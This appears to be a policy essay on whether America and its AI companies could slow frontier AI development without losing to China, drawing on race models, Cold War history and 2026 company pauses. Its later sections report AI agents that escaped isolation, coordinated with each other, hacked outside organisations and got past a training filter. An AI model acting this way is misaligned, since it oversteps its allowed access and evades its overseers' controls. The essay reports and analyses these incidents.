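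In the model, each state either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, with no risk. The 15% is based on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave outcomes as bad as extinction at least a 10% chance. A state that pauses can still win, though more slowly, so the model's "moratorium" is closer to careful development than to a halt.

They find four "worlds", which differ in what the two states end up doing. The table gives the values of *C* for each world when the winner takes everything and luck matters little. In the last column, the leader would have a 90% chance of winning if both sides raced or both paused.

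| World | What happens | Equal rivals | Leader 90% likely to win |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.0 |
| Trust | Both race or both pause, depending on what each expects | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur | 1.0 to 3.7 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.7 |

The range in which trust matters is much wider here than the stag hunt's range in the worked example, mainly because only the winner can cause a catastrophe. For equal rivals, doubling the role of luck lowers the limits of this range from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2, because rushing then does less to improve a rival's chance of winning.

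Subversion is the case that defenders of the necessity argument fear. Suppose *C* is 2. If the leader pauses and the laggard races, the leader's chance of coming first falls from 90% to 67%. The leader's expected payoff is still higher from pausing (0.57) than from racing (0.47), because it no longer risks causing the catastrophe itself. The laggard's chance of coming first rises from 10% to 33%, so despite the danger, its expected payoff is higher from racing (0.18) than from pausing (0.10). A leader can therefore be right to pause while its rival races, but the world still faces a catastrophe risk of about 5%, all of it from the laggard.

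A wider gap makes restraint easier for the leader and harder for the laggard. Equal rivals can agree to pause once *C* reaches 1.6, but a laggard with a 10% chance of winning stops only when *C* reaches 3.7, because it gives up so little by gambling. Chip controls that widened America's lead would therefore help America pause safely, but would also give China less to lose from a reckless attempt to catch up.

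The more a laggard fears defeat, the more it is tempted. If losing is worth 0.5 to it, the same laggard stops at a *C* of 1.3 instead of 3.7. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found something similar in a model of states deciding whether to use a technology before they know how to make it safe. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. A leader that wants to slow down safely could therefore try to make losing less bad for the laggard, for example by promising to share the benefits, as well as trying to widen its lead.

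### Rivals who watch each other

In the game described so far, each side chooses only once. Real developers can slow down, see what their rivals do, and speed up again. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this kind of adjustment to find out when two companies that care only about profit would pace themselves without any government telling them to. They published the paper less than two weeks after Amodei's call for pacing.

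In the model, safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than a company can develop AI at full speed. This knowledge sets a threshold for safe capability. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays at or below the threshold, but once it goes above, a disaster may strike at any moment and permanently end both companies' profits. Each company's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

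Suppose that a company's own progress at full speed raises its profits by 20% a year, that a rival's progress at full speed lowers them by 10%, and that safety advances at half of full speed. Suppose also that above the threshold the risk of disaster is the same every year. The formulas then give three regions:

- Below 5% a year, the companies race. Racing together raises profits by 10% a year and pacing together raises them by 5%, so the extra growth is worth more than the risk.
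- Between 5% and 10% a year, both racing and pacing are stable. Both companies would prefer to pace. But a company whose rival will never slow down loses 10% a year in growth by slowing alone, which is more than the risk it avoids.
- Above 10% a year, pacing is stable and a permanent race is not, because even a company facing such a rival gains by slowing down for a while.

The middle region works like a stag hunt, and the lowest works like deadlock. An antitrust exemption would achieve nothing in the lowest region, because neither company wants the agreement it would allow.

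Faster safety research makes pacing workable in more cases. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed, the limits would fall from 5% and 10% to 2% and 4%, because a company would give up less by staying at the threshold. A government can fund this research without any rival's consent.

When one company is ahead, pacing requires it to stop at some distance above the safety threshold and wait for its rival to catch up, which business leaders rarely offer to do. A leader that has gone far past the threshold would have to wait so long that it prefers to keep racing, so companies that intend to pace have a reason to begin early.

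The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model count a disaster only as lost profit, which makes the model a hard test for cooperation. With the numbers above, they would race at a risk of 4% a year, or about a one-in-three chance of disaster over ten years. Racing would be rational for the companies, but everyone else would have good reason to stop them. If the companies also cared about harm to other people, they would begin to pace at a lower risk.

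In the model, the longer a company can hide its progress, the more tempting it is to break a pact. AI companies use their newest systems internally before the public sees them. Suppose that a company's progress becomes visible, and begins to affect profits and risk, only after a delay. A company that breaks a pact can then race unnoticed until the delay ends. By the time its rival responds, it has a lead that the rival can never close, and it earns higher profits until a disaster comes.

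The greater the danger, the longer the delay pacing can withstand. If companies discount future profits by 15% a year, the formula gives a limit of about one year when the risk is 5.5% a year and nearly five years when it is 7%. Above 10%, pacing works however long the delay, and below 5% it fails however short the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators, such as METR, inside the companies could shorten the delay. Amodei's plan starts with this step, and the model supports putting it first.

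This seems to contradict the finding that information makes races more dangerous, but the models differ in whether rivals can respond to each other. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues, nobody can respond to a rival's change of speed, so learning that a rival is close can only alarm a team. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond when a rival speeds up, and the prospect of that response keeps both slow. Openness about capabilities may therefore be harmful before an agreement but essential after one. An evaluator could reduce this tension by reporting whether a company has broken a limit without publishing exactly how far it is behind its rival.

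### What goes into the payoffs

Critics can fairly object that nobody has measured *C*, and that a modeller can adjust it to get a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. The models can't prove that states should hold back, but they can show what someone has to believe to say that racing is the best choice whatever the rival does. With equal rivals and a 15% risk for each, they have to believe that the gap between losing and catastrophe is less than 2.33 times the gap between winning and losing. Someone who expects the catastrophe to be extinction and defeat to be survivable can hardly believe this, though someone who expects defeat to mean permanent tyranny might.

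Governments also act on the risk they perceive, and two governments may perceive it differently. Suppose that in the worked example, with *C* at 2.6, A thinks each racer carries a 15% risk and B thinks it is 3%. On B's estimate, racing is the dominant strategy until *C* reaches about 16, so B races. A would have held back if B had, but now it expects −0.36 from racing and −0.39 from holding back, so it races too. One government that thinks the risk is low is enough to start a race that the other wanted to avoid. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress that both governments must share an assessment of the danger, and each must know that the other shares it.

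Roussel and colleagues think that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, which would make a pause more likely. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up since 2023. This is good evidence about researchers and the public but weaker evidence about the people who would make the decision, since Trump has rejected a slowdown even though most of those signs of worry already existed.

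States and companies are not single players either. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American government also plays a game against the opposition party, with an election every four years, and may prefer quick success to greater safety over a decade. Companies and researchers within each country also race each other. A company's payoffs can differ sharply from its country's. If an AI system did a trillion dollars of damage to other people, the company's shareholders could lose only their shares, so for them *C* might be close to 0 and racing would be dominant. Its government would bear far more of the damage, and might at the same time be in a stag hunt with a rival government. In that case the government can change the company's game by law, for example by requiring it to insure against the damage. This reasoning does not apply to a disaster that kills everyone, because the shareholders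 would die too.

With more than two players, mutual restraint becomes harder. Suppose that five equal rivals play the worked example. If all of them hold back, each wins only a fifth of the time, while one that races alone wins 85% of the time. Racing alone is worthwhile until *C* reaches 4.33, compared with 2.33 for two rivals. But joining the race becomes less worthwhile as more rivals race, because the racers share the prize and each adds to the danger. With *C* at 3.5, two rivals would both hold back. Among five, one would race and the other four would hold back, because joining would leave them worse off. An agreement among five would have to promise each of them more than a fifth of the prize, or make racing alone much less attractive than it would otherwise be.

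## Whether the rival would go ahead and overtake

The necessity argument holds only if a rival would go ahead after we stopped and would overtake us soon enough to matter. A government working out its payoffs therefore has to know what its rival intends and how fast it can move, but it usually guesses at both. American leaders made several such guesses between 1939 and 1961, and historians can now check them against what the rivals were doing.

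### The German bomb

The physicists who feared a German atomic bomb in 1939 knew that Germans had been the first to split a heavy atom. But Germany decided against a full bomb programme in June 1942, according to Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022). Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the German physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany was also short of materials and workers, and Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, could not rule out that the reaction would ignite the atmosphere.

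The historian David Holloway says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that when Speer asked Heisenberg what resources he needed, Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer thought the physicists were not serious. Holloway has seen an estimate that about 1,000 people worked on the entire German project.

General Groves sent investigators to Europe, the Alsos Mission, to find out how far the Germans had got. The Allies learned only towards the end of 1944, when Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, that there was no German bomb to beat. More than two years earlier, Germany had decided not to build one.

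The American effort to win a race for the bomb also created that race. In early 1945 the Soviet project was no bigger than the German one, and that May its leaders asked for only 400 more people at their main laboratory. After Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the country's first priority, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it, many of them mining uranium. The Manhattan Project probably brought nuclear weapons forward by less than the decade Belfield thinks possible, since Britain had decided in 1941 to build a bomb, and Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have built one without their spies' help, though more slowly.

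Christian Ruhl of Founders Pledge, which advises donors, replied to Belfield that the scientists were right to go ahead, given what they knew. Hitler might have become the only leader with atomic bombs, and even a small chance of that was worth a great effort to prevent. This is a good defence of starting the project, but not of continuing it once the danger had gone, so information about the rival is very valuable. If the Allies had learned of the German decision in 1942, they would have had more than two years to reconsider.

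### Missiles and bombers

In the summer of 1958 Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, read secret American forecasts of the Soviet missile force. The Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred intercontinental missiles, perhaps as early as 1959 and almost certainly by 1961, and thousands later in the 1960s. A new estimate in 1961 found only four, which meant the forecasts had been too high by a factor of fifty or more.

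Ellsberg concluded that the Soviet Union could have built many more missiles in the years after its first test but had chosen not to, even though those years were its only chance to gain a force that could disarm America in a surprise attack. He and his colleagues had assumed that a hostile government able to build such a force would do so. Belfield thinks the American reaction brought the build-up of these missiles forward by about five years.

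American analysts had overestimated the Soviet bomber fleet before the missile gap, which should have made them more careful. From 1954 to 1957 they estimated that the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range bombers, and America expanded its own fleet to more than 2,500. The Soviet Union had 30 of its M-4 bombers in 1956 and built only 93 in total.

Belfield's last example is the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Nixon gave up America's biological weapons in 1969, and both countries signed a treaty banning them in 1972. Soviet leaders wrongly assumed that the Americans would cheat, and partly for that reason they secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The Soviet Union was racing against nobody, but from the American side it was a rival that went ahead after America had stopped.

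Belfield and Ruhl acknowledge in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) that not all sprints for new military technologies are mistaken. Belfield also mentions an American estimate that the Soviet Union would need a decade to build an atomic bomb. It needed four years and six weeks after the first American test, as most American atomic scientists had predicted, according to the physicist Herbert York (*The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1975). Belfield's cases show that governments can be badly wrong about a rival, but they don't show how often this happens, because he was looking for mistaken races.

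### The hydrogen bomb

People who feared that the Soviet Union would build a hydrogen bomb were right. After the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, the physicist Edward Teller and others urged America to develop the weapon, then called the "Super", as fast as possible. It would use an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion and might be 1,000 times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan. In a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the Atomic Energy Commission told President Truman that one Super could obliterate 100 square miles or more.

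The Commission asked its scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, what to do. The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but all eight members present opposed an all-out effort. Six wanted America to renounce the Super unconditionally, because they thought it might become a weapon of genocide. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to make the same pledge.

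Six of the advisers acknowledged that the Russians might succeed in building a Super, but argued that an American programme would not deter them from trying. If the Russians used the weapon on America, they said, America could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. Fermi and Rabi added that a country developing a Super would have to test it, and that others could probably detect the test from a distance. The committee was not asking America to disarm, since it also recommended producing more nuclear material and doing more work on atomic bombs for the battlefield. Its case held even if the Soviet Union went ahead, provided America would still be safe if it came second.

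Supporters of the Super thought Soviet success was only a matter of time. They argued that if America held back, it would at best become a second-class power and at worst would in effect surrender.

Truman decided on 31 January 1950 to continue work on the hydrogen bomb. By a widely repeated account, he asked his advisers whether the Russians could build one, and when they said yes, he replied that America had no choice. In public he said he had to make sure the country could defend itself against any possible aggressor, and that the work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control (Truman Library, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). Six weeks later he ordered an all-out programme. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) attributes that order partly to the news that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviet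 Union.

If the account is accurate, Truman asked only about Soviet ability. He could not tell from the answer whether the Soviet leaders would go ahead if America held back, or how much danger America would be in if they did.

The Soviet Union would almost certainly have gone ahead with the hydrogen bomb even if the United States had held back. Andrei Sakharov joined a Soviet group studying the weapon in June 1948 (American Institute of Physics, *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*), 19 months before Truman decided to pursue it. Sakharov later became a dissident and won the Nobel Peace Prize, so he had little reason to flatter either government. He judged that Soviet leaders would have seen any American renunciation, temporary or permanent, as "a clever feint" or as stupidity, and would have exploited it either way (quoted in EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov*).

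Holloway's account of Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the Soviet bomb project, makes this easy to believe. In 1941 Soviet spies obtained a British report that correctly explained how to build an atomic bomb, and Beria suspected a trap because the information was too good. He would hardly have trusted an announcement by Truman.

It is less clear that the Soviet Union would have gained much by going ahead alone. America tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952. A month later Beria cited signs of American tests when he told his scientists to make every effort to finish their own bomb. They tested a smaller and simpler device in August 1953, but did not test one comparable to the American design until 1955. York concluded that following the committee's advice would almost surely not have led to disaster. America could have kept its atomic bombs, continued basic research and resumed work on the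 hydrogen bomb when it detected a Soviet test. America would probably have been behind for a few years, and people disagreed at the time about how dangerous that would be.

So Sakharov's judgement is strong evidence that a hostile, secretive government would not follow a rival's example of restraint, but weaker evidence against holding back while remaining able to retaliate and catch up.

### China's aims and its distance from the frontier

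Outsiders can compare American and Chinese AI now, because Chinese companies let anyone download most of their best models. The Chinese government's aims are harder to judge. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a US House committee that companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI, but that Chinese policymakers and the industry as a whole are more focused on efficiency, on getting people to use AI and on putting it into physical machines. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) also finds that the idea of a single race oversimplifies what the two countries want.

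This may mean America is again racing harder than its rival. But the Soviet atomic project also looked modest in May 1945, and became enormous once America showed what the bomb could do. China's current aims may change if an American company demonstrates something similar.

ChinaTalk estimates that China is 6–7 months behind the United States in AI, based mainly on work by the research group Epoch AI, which compares the release dates of models with similar ability. The real gap may be about two months longer, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

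The second estimate, of 13–14 months without help from American work, starts from computing power. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, calculated from past progress that this advantage alone should put the American companies about 13 months ahead. It then estimated that Chinese companies close half of that gap by training on the outputs of American models. There is little evidence about how much this training helps, so the 13-month estimate is much less certain than the estimate of 6–7 months. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* gives a smaller gap of three to six months, which one analyst thinks could almost double without the copying.

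### Why a follower slows when the leader does

Training on another model's outputs, which AI developers call distillation, lets a follower skip the most expensive part of the work. American companies now use more than half of their computing power to let models attempt difficult problems and learn from the results. Once a model has learned to solve them, another developer can collect its answers and train its own model to imitate them. DeepSeek raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8% by training it on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's best model. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

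Followers save money in other ways too. They can buy training data for much less a few months after the leader did, read about methods that have already worked, and avoid those that failed. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist who rides close behind another to avoid the wind. If the leader slows down, a follower can catch up, but to go further it has to pay full price for new data and find out for itself which methods work.

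Some Chinese developers see the same limit. According to *The Imitation Trap*, from the newsletter AI Under Heaven, ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models. A Chinese news outlet reported that he did so because copying could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to surpass the leader. One of the newsletter's sources said DeepSeek might have been working on self-driving cars by now if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

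How long America could slow down without being overtaken therefore depends on which lead we count. Amodei wrote, in a passage quoted by Qian, that China will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead. If America stopped completely, China would catch up after roughly 6–7 months, which is the visible lead. America's lead of about 13 months over what China could do alone is a better guide to when China would overtake it.

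Suppose that lead is 13 months. Let *s* be the speed of American development and *f* the speed of Chinese development without anything new to copy, both as multiples of the usual American speed. If *f* is greater than *s*, China overtakes after

13 / (*f* − *s*) months

| | Chinese speed stays at 1 | Chip controls cut it to 0.5 | Only China automates its research and reaches 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
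| America stops | 13 months | 26 months | 4 months |
| America goes at half speed | 26 months | never | 5 months |
| America goes at 80% speed | 65 months | never | 6 months |

These are illustrations, not forecasts. If copying lets a Chinese company reach the frontier cheaply, it can spend what it saved on going further, so the true times in the first column may be shorter. Using the visible lead of 6.5 months instead would halve every time.

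The last column is the most worrying for supporters of a slowdown. It could happen if America limited the use of AI in AI research and China did not. But it would require China to triple its speed with far fewer chips, and America to keep its limits even as it saw this happening. If China did triple its speed, America would lose its lead in about six and a half months even at its usual speed, so slowing slightly would make little difference.

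### Limiting the work or delaying the release

ChinaTalk considers two ways for America to slow down. One is to limit what goes into development, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate research. America would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it, because each step in capability requires a multiple of the computing power used for the last one. If a 16-fold advantage, which is four doublings, gives a lead of 13 months, and every doubling adds the same amount, then each adds just over three months. American companies could then give up half of their computing power and still be almost ten months ahead of what China could do alone.

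The other way is to develop models at full speed but test them for longer before release. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the real gap between American and Chinese models, and perhaps widen it. If American companies held every model for six more months, the material available for Chinese companies to copy would be six months older. Chinese models would seem to customers to be catching up, but the best American models, still unreleased, would be ahead.

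Delaying a model's release protects the public if the model is easy to misuse. But the company still builds the model just as soon, so the delay does little about an AI that escapes or attacks outside computers during training, as OpenAI's agents did in the summer of 2026. A release delay is therefore the policy that sets America back least, but it also does the least about the danger that led Amodei to propose pacing.

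Ordinary safety tests cost even less. Scott Alexander estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that they would add about 0.1% to the cost of training a leading model, or 1% including delays and complications. If doubling computing power is worth about three months, 1% is worth less than two days.

### Forethought on the advantage in chips

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that America's advantage in computing power, which he puts at nine to one, matters more than a lead of several months. He assumes that people would keep using existing models while research slowed.

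A leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese one. Researchers cannot divide all their work among more machines, so Parrack estimates that this advantage makes the American company's research only about 1.9 times as fast when both sides have equally capable AI. The American company could therefore use some of its lead to work on safety, then match its Chinese competitor's speed with less than a third of its own computing power, or pull ahead again by using twice as much computing power as its competitor.

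Even if China matched America in AI capability, America could still run far more AI. Suppose China has 1 unit of computing power and America has 9. If each uses half a unit for research, China has 0.5 left to run its models and America has 8.5, which is 17 times as much. Parrack thinks this would let America set several AI defenders against every Chinese attacker. That is reassuring if defence takes a few times as much effort as attack, but not if one successful attack can do irreparable harm.

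Parrack also argues that a slower pace might not delay progress at all. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and had to notify more than 100 organisations about its agents' behaviour. A company that avoided such accidents might progress as fast as one that rushed and repeatedly had to stop. This is plausible, though one company's experience is little evidence for it.

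### If China gets the chips

Parrack discusses three objections to his argument: that China might pool its computing power, that export controls might fail, and that America might lose its lead by accident.

Pooling its computing power would help China less than it seems. If the largest American company has a quarter of America's computing power, it has 2.25 times as much as all of China. A single Chinese project would have less than half as much as that company even if it used every chip in the country, which would leave none to run AI for anyone else. China's computing power is also spread over many separate data centres, which makes it hard to train one large model. Somala warned in *Ban the H20* (2025) that this spread matters less as progress comes to depend on running models rather than training them, because running them is easier to divide between sites.

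A failure of export controls would be more serious. Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if America's new rule on overseas data centres cuts off all the computing power it rents abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Zhipu's next flagship model is already late, partly because American companies have made distillation harder. The gap could grow to nine months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

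Supporters of a slowdown should not count distillation twice. If American companies manage to stop it altogether, China will fall further behind, but an American slowdown will then have less effect on China, because Chinese developers will already have stopped copying American models. The companies probably will not stop all of it. Anthropic says its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Companies can hide a model's reasoning but not the code it writes for a customer, which a Chinese developer can run, check and train on. Because AI research is mostly software, this kind of copying could also help a follower most.

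### Analysts who expect China to catch up

Several writers think the controls will backfire by giving China a reason to replace American chips. AI Central argues that each round of restrictions made this shift more predictable, and notes that Huawei is now mass-producing replacements and that China's leading AI company has launched advanced models on Chinese chips. Gradient Flow's *Why AI Efficiency Outruns Hardware Shortages* expects Chinese competitors to keep closing the gap, citing the $30.9 billion of chipmaking equipment that China imported in 2024, before further restrictions. Investors and executives quoted in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* expect short-term difficulty, then a faster move to domestic chips.

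They are probably right about the direction, but whether America can slow down without being overtaken depends on the timing. According to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, the first Chinese chip as good as Nvidia's H100, an American chip from 2022, will not appear until late 2027. By then Nvidia expects to sell a chip with 26 times the performance of Huawei's. Paul Triolo, a consultant interviewed in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. A one-year slowdown would end before most of China's effort had produced results, but a five-year one might not.

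Others expect China to make up for scarce chips with better methods. DeepSeek has found ways to do more with fewer chips, and other companies soon copied its methods. But Martijn Rasser, quoted in The Cipher Brief, describes this strategy as adapting other people's achievements, which means someone else has to make them first. American companies can also use Chinese discoveries and test more ideas of their own.

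Qian examines similar claims about talent, electricity and data. China generates about twice as much electricity as America, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and electricity does not replace the missing chips. Of 100 leading Chinese-born researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. She concludes that none of these advantages would matter much during a slowdown.

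Single events can change opinion about the American lead in AI faster than they change the lead itself. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Aqib Zakaria said in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* that it was "shattering that illusion" of a growing American lead. Around the same time, a co-founder of Zhipu predicted that China would match Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that had alarmed Washington, before the end of the year (ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*). By November the best American model scored 65 on one widely used index and the best Chinese model 47, and sources expected Zhipu's flagship in 2027. The next Chinese release may shift opinion back.

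### Theft and a long pause

Better chips would help China catch up gradually, but stealing a finished model could erase the American lead in a day. Parrack calls a lead that a rival can steal "functionally illusory" and says the leading American companies are not on course to protect themselves from a determined state. There is a precedent in the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union caught up within four years of the war, which Belfield attributes to its spies in the Manhattan Project.

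Theft is a problem whether a country races or slows down. If America hurries and China steals the result, China gets a more dangerous system sooner, from a company that had less time to secure it. Parrack therefore wants American companies to use some of the time gained by pacing to improve their security. China would still have fewer chips to run and improve a stolen model, so theft would let it catch up but not necessarily overtake.

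A long pause is harder to defend. If China's computing power tripled every year and America's stayed the same, a ninefold American advantage would disappear in two years. America could avoid this by continuing to build data centres during the pause and using them to run existing models, as Parrack proposes, but it would then need to be able to resume research quickly. Its researchers might have left, and a government that had told the public the work was too dangerous might find it hard to restart it.

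On the present evidence, America could probably slow down for a year without being overtaken, if it protects its models and its chip controls hold. It has much less reason to expect that it could stay ahead through a five-year slowdown, and a safety problem that takes that long to solve would require China to slow down too.

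## Whether competing companies can slow down

Even if America can safely slow development for a year, it will do so only if its own companies stop racing each other. This should be easier to arrange than a treaty with China, because one government has authority over all the companies. So far they have relied mostly on their own promises.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on safeguards for dangerous capabilities. It added a clause allowing it to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the rival's. OpenAI explained that a rival's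 release could raise the danger everywhere and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it.

This replaceability argument is sound for only some dangers. If a terrorist can already get help with a pathogen from one model, training a second model to refuse him prevents little. But a second AI that might escape its developer's control adds a risk of its own, however careless the first developer was.

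In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped the pledge in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

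CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that Amodei called for a federal transparency law in June 2025 because companies that were voluntarily publishing their safety plans might lose the incentive to do so as their models became more powerful. Eight months later, Anthropic was still publishing its plans but had promised less in them.

### OpenAI's pauses

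In mid-July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR later found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

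On 7 August OpenAI paused internal work on its next model, GPT-6 Astra, wherever that work did not meet stricter controls. On 18 August it announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that prepares its latest models for release. It delayed its largest planned run of this training until 28 August, and six days later began releasing Astra to selected customers.

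On 20 September an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and, by 25 September, had paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. The pause did not cover its less capable models. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India reported that this incident triggered the pause, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. A few days after the pause, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given.

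OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, a memo published on 30 November, that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. Unconfirmed reports put its annual revenue at more than $40 billion in mid-August and almost $70 billion at the end of September, so the first pause did not visibly hurt sales. But that revenue came from models OpenAI had already trained, and any loss from a pause in training would appear later.

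These pauses show that a leading company can stop important work for weeks and survive. They are weaker evidence that it would slow down before anything went wrong, because OpenAI acted after its agents had attacked outsiders or bypassed its controls.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic also had incidents. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, and in August it paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted this delay. He wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and said he would extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory.

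Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Anthropic's CEO calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the usual gap is three months, six weeks is about half of it.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, and it is moving more than 100 technical staff into safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable, though safety research can go ahead during that time.

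Much of the work on capabilities continued during Anthropic's six-week training delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company kept doing smaller-scale internal research, which Amodei expects to recover some of the lost time. It had also released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. A company can start one training run much later and lose little time overall if its researchers keep finding better methods while they wait.

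Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't check the delay because they never saw Anthropic's original schedule. The blog accepts that the company did postpone something, because Anthropic's October filing to investors had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The filing listed safety measures among the risks to revenue. Yet the shares closed 15.9% higher when Amodei published his essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Some funds had to buy the shares that day because an important stock index was adding the company, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay. But it does make it hard to argue that investors would have ruined Anthropic for waiting six weeks.

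Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, although its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* attributes the shorter period to pressure from investors and competitors. If that is right, the difference roughly measures how much longer the company would be willing to wait if its rivals had to wait too.

### Why slowing down together may be illegal

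On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, and that this would give subscribers less for their money. Their evidence includes the statement employees signed in July, and the public replies in which Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with Amodei on the day he published his essay.

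The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that agree to improve their products more slowly resemble a cartel that agrees to produce less, because customers cannot avoid the restriction by switching to a competitor. In a lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, the plaintiffs argue that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

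Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down alone. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) says they also do not oppose companies asking the government for rules. One plaintiff, the lawyer Cheyenne Hunt, wants stricter regulation. In The Tribune's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google face federal antitrust lawsuit*, she accuses the companies of making a private deal just as Congress was close to passing binding law, and says they can rewrite that deal whenever they like.

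The plaintiffs first have to prove an agreement existed. An executive who publicly agrees with an essay has not necessarily promised his competitors anything, and the essay described limits on speed as something companies still had to negotiate. OpenAI's own incidents are also an obvious explanation for its later pause. The plaintiffs' case would be stronger if the private meetings Hunt alleges did take place and produced specific commitments.

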